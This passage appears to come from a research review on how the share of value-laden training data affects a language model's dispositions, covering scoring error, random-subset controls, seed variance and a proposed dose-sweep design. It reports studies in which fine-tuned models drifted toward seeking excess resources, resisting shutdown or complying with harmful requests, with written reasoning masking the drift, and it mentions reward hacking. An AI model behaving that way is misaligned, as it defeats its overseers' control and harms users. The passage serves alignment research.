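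The data from Tice and colleagues suggest that counting documents by scenario would be a mistake. The full dose had about 2,800 documents for each test question it covered, which happens to fall within the range for facts. The late doses had only about 250 per question, assuming the documents were drawn evenly, but changed the base model at least as much. The textbook questions had none. If dispositions have a frequency threshold, it probably applies to the pattern all the scenarios share.

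### How scoring errors bend a curve

So far, "dose" has meant the number of documents that actually have the wanted property. A developer who relies on scores controls only the number of high-scoring documents, and these two numbers can differ enough to change the shape of a curve.

Suppose that a document's score S equals its true value V plus random error, and that both are normally distributed. Among documents with a given score, the average true value is then

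E[V | S] = μ + λ(S − μ)

where μ is the corpus average and λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If half the variation is error, documents that score 2 points above average are really only 1 point above it. Their effect on the model will look half as strong as it would with a perfect scorer.

Errors also become more common as the developer works down the ranking. The next table describes an invented corpus in which 0.5% of the text has the wanted property. The developer adds one extra copy of each of the highest-scoring documents. The true response is a straight line that falls 36 percentage points for each 1% of useful text added.

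| High-scoring text added | Precision | Useful text added | Reduction in misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 3 points |
| 0.5% | 60% | 0.30% | 11 points |
| 1% | 40% | 0.40% | 14 points |
| 2% | 22% | 0.44% | 16 points |

The response seems to level off after about 0.5% when plotted against the first column. The model could have improved much further, but the classifier had no more good documents to find. If the response had jumped only once useful text reached 0.5%, the experiment would have shown no effect at any dose. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by having people label a sample of the selected text at each dose and plotting the response against the share of useful text.

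Systematic error in a value classifier can produce an effect that has nothing to do with values, whereas random error only weakens a real effect. The classifier might give high scores to any careful discussion of AI ethics, or to polished prose. A model trained on the documents it selects might then change because they contain more text about AI or are better edited. Averaging over more documents reduces random error but not systematic error.

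In OpenAI's midtraining study, models trained on stories about good AI and models trained on stories about bad AI both did at least as well on the conversational tests as models trained without the stories. A score that selected text only for being about AI could therefore have seemed to work.

### The random-subset control

To find out whether selecting documents by score matters, researchers can compare three models. One gets no extra documents, one gets the highest-scoring n tokens, and one gets n tokens drawn at random from the same pool. The gap between the second and third models measures the effect of selecting by score, and the gap between the first and third measures the effect of adding text from that pool. For a stricter test, researchers can match the random documents to the selected ones in subject and format, so that only the values differ.

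Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran such a control while fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. They scored each example by its written reasoning, giving the most weight to signs that the writer backtracked after noticing a mistake. A model trained on the 15,607 highest-scoring examples averaged 69.5 on their benchmark, compared with 69.0 for one trained on 15,607 random examples and 69.5 for one trained on all 62,562. They had predicted before the experiment that selection would win by more than two points.

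They conclude that data selection does nothing, which is too strong. Each figure comes from one training run, and identical runs elsewhere in the paper varied with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of about 6 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect of several points in either direction. The random subset also scored fairly well on the selection measure, averaging 0.59 against 0.84 for the selected subset, so the contrast between them was mild. And the experiment measured accuracy rather than a disposition. It does show how a researcher can credit a selection score with a benefit that came from the dataset itself, a mistake the pair say they had made before running it.

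### Differences between identical runs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos got the 4.4-point figure by training one configuration three times and changing only the random seed, which set some of the starting parameters and the order of the data. Many studies skip this test. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe the researchers had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions.

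Pretraining appears steadier, though not on every measure. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were at the largest size and had spikes in loss during training.

Models trained with different seeds can have similar average scores but answer individual questions differently. Models that differed only in seed had an agreement score of about 0.5 on individual questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Measures of gender bias, the closest the study came to measuring a disposition, varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the bias tests are unreliable. If so, similar tests of values may be unreliable too.

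Rare material may add to the variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that models trained with different seeds agree less about infrequent tokens and content words than about frequent tokens and function words. A disposition learned from 0.1% of the text could therefore vary more between runs than general ability does. No one seems to have measured this directly.

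Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for how many seeds each condition needs. To detect a true difference Δ nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, with a standard deviation of σ between runs, a study needs about

n = 2 · [(1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ]²

runs per condition. With σ at 4.4 points, the 36-point drop from 45% to 9% needs only one. Telling the line from the exponential at half the dose means separating 27% from 18%, which takes about five.

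The number of runs needed per dose depends heavily on σ, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it. The estimate is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Separating the curves would take two runs per dose at the low end of that interval and about 200 at the high end. The σ for accuracy also may not apply to dispositions. In the same three runs, the share of reasoning written in Greek stayed at essentially 100%, although a measure that high has little room to vary. A study of dispositions would first have to estimate σ for its own test by repeating the untreated run several times.

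### The closest experiments to a direct sweep

No published experiment appears to have scored pretraining documents for values and then trained models on different shares of the high-scoring ones. *Do LLMs Have Values?* proposes a procedure that would allow this, since a developer can keep more or fewer documents by changing the permitted distance from the target values. But a larger distance also admits documents that fit the target less well, so the average quality of the dose would fall as it grew, as in the invented corpus above.

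The most complete dose series for a disposition comes from fine-tuning and uses known harmful examples instead of scores. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on medical advice and varied the subtly harmful share from none to all. Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, but Llama doesn't. The tests measured, among other things, whether a model would seek resources beyond what its task required, accept being shut down, or comply with harmful requests.

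The shape of Qwen's curve depended on whether the model was allowed to reason. With reasoning on, the models behaved like one trained only on correct advice even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and changed only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same models became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Their internal activity also changed steadily with the dose. An experimenter who tested only with reasoning on would have reported a threshold and a wide range of safe doses.

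Even a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text hid roughly half as much, although Kaplan considers this estimate less certain. The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it wasn't planning misconduct and then covering it up.

The choice of test also affects whether a change shows up and at what dose. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of disposition, the overall score didn't move even though the scores for two of the seven clearly did. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) varied the share of incorrect code in a fine-tuning set. Scores on a test for insecure code rose above their baseline at a lower share than scores on the test for broad misalignment did. A threshold therefore applies to a particular test, and narrow tests may detect a change at lower doses.

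*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead varied the share of synthetic documents meant to stop a model from connecting reward hacking (cheating to earn a training reward) with broader misconduct. Models trained on these documents still scored as more misaligned than the baseline. Diluting the documents with ordinary pretraining text, from half the mixture to 10% and then 1%, made the scores slightly worse.

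The number of synthetic documents fell from about 56,000 to 1,500 over this range, yet the score hardly changed. Perhaps 1,500 documents were already enough to saturate the effect, or perhaps any extra training of this kind would have raised the score. A run with the same amount of ordinary text and no synthetic documents would distinguish between the two explanations.

### A design that could identify the shape

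An experimenter can remove several confounders by reserving a fixed slot in the training data. Suppose the slot is 1% of every batch in every run. At the full dose, it contains only chosen documents. At lower doses, random documents from the same pool replace some of the chosen ones, and at zero dose they replace all of them. All the models then train on the same number of tokens, the slot displaces the same ordinary text in each run, and any chosen documents appear at the same points in training. The zero-dose run also serves as the random-subset control.

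Existing experiments fall short of this in small ways. Tice and colleagues added their synthetic documents to the ordinary text, so the treated models trained on 1% more tokens than the untreated one. For the filtered model, they refilled the corpus by resampling the remaining pages, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens in a 500-billion-token run. Neither difference is likely to explain a 36-point drop, but they could matter when distinguishing a rate of 18% from one of 27%.

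The doses should be spaced logarithmically, because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of any threshold. A suitable set would be zero plus the five nonzero doses other than 0.5% in the first column of the opening table. The nonzero doses cover a hundredfold range, from 0.01% to 1%, or 55 million to 5.5 billion tokens in a 550-billion-token run. The three example curves differ most at 0.3%, where they predict 34%, 25% and 9%. Below 0.1%, the line and the exponential are nearly indistinguishable, so doses in that range are mainly useful for detecting an early step. Further doses should go where the first results show the curve is steepest.

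Researchers should then give every model the same post-training and test it before and after. The tests should include subjects and formats that the chosen documents don't cover, tasks in which the model uses tools, and, for models that reason, runs with reasoning on and off. The report should give separate results alongside any averages, since an average can hide a change in one disposition. When a dose seems to have no effect, the report should state how large an effect the test could have missed, as Kaplan does.

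Such a study would be expensive but feasible. Six doses with five seeds each would require 30 models. The runs by Tice and colleagues cost about $35,000 per model, so pretraining all 30 from scratch would cost roughly $1 million. Applying the doses only during a 50-billion-token midtraining stage would cut this to about $95,000 at the same price per token, plus the cost of pretraining one shared base model. This cheaper version would test only late doses, and its seeds would miss any variation that arises during pretraining, but it could still show which doses are worth repeating in full-length runs.
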